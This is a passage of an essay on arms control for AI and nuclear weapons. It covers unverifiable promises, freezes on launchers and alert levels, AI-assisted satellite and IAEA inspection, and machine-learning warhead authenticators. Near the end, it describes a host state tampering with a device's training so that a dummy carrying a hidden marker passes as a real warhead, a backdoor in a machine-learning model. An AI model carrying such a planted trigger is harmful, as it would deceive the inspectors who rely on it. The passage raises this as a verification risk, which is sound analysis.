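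Weak verification can also lead to accusations that nobody can settle. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, but both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime. They mostly seem to have done so, yet American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because scientists disagreed about how to estimate an explosion's size from tremors measured far away.

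Other agreements need no inspectors because the countries involved can see violations themselves. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, American and Soviet captains had to avoid manoeuvring dangerously near each other's ships. Su and colleagues suggest using this and a similar 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities as models for rules on AI. For example, states could agree on how uncrewed underwater vehicles should behave near other countries' submarines. A navy that detected a vehicle could judge its behaviour without knowing anything about its software.

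These cases suggest that an unverified limit works best when cheating offers little advantage. A promise not to let a machine order a nuclear launch comes fairly close to meeting that condition, since most leaders want to keep that power for themselves. A weaker state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might feel differently, as the Soviet Union did when it built Perimeter. A promise not to use AI to find mobile missiles is much less reliable, because a state that broke it might gain a decisive advantage in a war, and a state that kept it could end up worse off than if it had signed nothing.

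Lin reaches a similar conclusion and advises states not to rely on mutual promises to give up AI that threatens each other's forces. That is good advice about what to sign but a weaker reason to refuse talks, since governments could use talks to find out which limits they can check. Daley gives the example of an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used many of the group's ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

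The wording of Article VI does not rule out agreements that cannot be verified. It requires "strict and effective international control" for a treaty on general and complete disarmament, but not for the other "effective measures" it mentions. A state could argue that a measure nobody can check is not effective. That argument has some force against a ban on AI targeting, but little against an agreement that each country will review its own systems, because such reviews can prevent accidents even if the other country never reviews its own.

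### Checking the effects instead

Governments could also limit the conditions that make faulty software so dangerous, instead of limiting the software itself. A false warning is much more likely to start a war if missiles are ready to launch within minutes. If a country needed a day to prepare them, officers would have time to discover the mistake, whether it came from a neural network, a faulty chip or a training tape.

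Launcher numbers are the easiest of these to check. Kimball estimates that Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800 strategic launchers, China about 550 including empty silos, and France and the United Kingdom about 96 together. He argues that the five countries could verify a freeze at these levels largely with satellites and other national means. Outside researchers have found and counted new Chinese silos in commercial satellite photographs.

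Outside observers can only partly determine a nuclear force's alert level. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had launched several intercontinental missiles in "quick succession" a year earlier. Such a test gives some evidence of how fast a force can fire, whatever software it uses. But satellites cannot show whether a missile in a closed silo is ready to launch, or what orders a submarine has received.

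States could make low alert easier to verify by changing the hardware, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles or piling earth on silo doors so that opening them would take hours and heavy machinery. Inspectors could check either arrangement without learning anything about the command system. Submarines would be harder to include, because a navy cannot easily remove the warheads from a submarine on patrol. In a crisis, each side might also rush to restore its missiles to alert, and the faster side might be tempted to strike first.

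Limits on launchers and alert levels would not deal with every danger from AI. They would not stop a state from using AI to track submarines, and a freeze on launchers would not slow a decision to launch. These limits also require more of governments than a promise about software does, which may be why the nuclear-weapon states have been more willing to promise human control than to take missiles off alert.

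Still, effects are probably the better main target for limits. Inspectors can check effects with methods they already know, and the limits would still apply when engineers replaced the software. Such limits are also closer to the parties' 2000 promise to reduce the operational status of nuclear weapons. Rules about AI could supplement them where a visible connection or a human approval makes a difference.

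### AI as an inspector's tool

AI could also help verify these limits. A freeze on launchers would require analysts to search enormous numbers of satellite photographs for new silos, garages and roads. Software can do the first search and pass likely finds to an analyst.

Mistakes matter less in searching for secret launch sites than in missile warning. Suppose a program searches a million squares of land, ten of which contain a secret launch site. It finds nine of the sites and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other squares. Analysts would get about 1,000 false alarms, but they could take several weeks to check them and order new photographs of anything suspicious. A duty officer has only a few minutes to judge a report of incoming missiles.

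The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material under Article III, might use AI in much the same way. Global Security Review's *Navigating the AI and Nuclear Nexus* (2026) describes "AI agents", partly autonomous programs that could compare a state's declarations with satellite images and other data much faster than people can. The article gives no error rates. Before relying on such an agent, the IAEA would need to know how many secret activities it misses and how many innocent ones it flags. Missed activities are very hard to count because there are few confirmed cases on which to test the agent.

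Alvira recommends that NPT parties start with using AI in inspections because nuclear command is too sensitive. Cooperation on inspections might build some trust, and every party has a stake in them. But inspections under Article III check whether non-nuclear-weapon states keep their promises. Those states could fairly object if the parties used AI to inspect them more thoroughly before addressing the nuclear-weapon states' own use of AI.

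Inspected states can also try to deceive the software. They could build decoys or disguise a site as a farm, and test these on a similar program before the satellite passes over. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describes a technological arms race between tools that help states build nuclear weapons and tools that help others detect them. An inspector's program that works well this year might therefore do much worse once states learn to fool it.

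According to Global Security Review, states have been reluctant to let the IAEA use "black box" algorithms, whose outputs nobody can explain, and an accusation based on one could damage the legitimacy of the whole inspection system. The IAEA could avoid much of this problem by using AI only to decide where to look. An inspector who then finds undeclared uranium at the site can show it to other governments without having to explain why the program flagged the site.

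AI might be most valuable in authenticating warheads. New START's inspectors counted covered cones on missiles, and the treaty did not track warheads after crews removed them. A treaty that limited all warheads, or required states to destroy them, would need a way to confirm that an object in a container was a real warhead. Measuring the object's radiation could confirm this, but a full measurement would also reveal design secrets. Engineers have therefore worked on "information barriers", devices that take the measurement, hide it, and show the inspector only a green or red light.

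A machine-learning program inside such a device might recognise a warhead from a deliberately blurred measurement. To train it, engineers would need many measurements of real warheads and convincing fakes, but states keep these secret, so most of the training data would have to come from simulations. The host might also tamper with the training so that the device accepted a dummy as a real warhead if it contained some harmless marker.

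The inspector would then again have to check what a piece of software does, but this check is easier because the device has a single purpose and contains no military secrets until someone uses it. The two countries could build several identical copies together and let the inspector choose one at random for the measurement and another to take home and examine.
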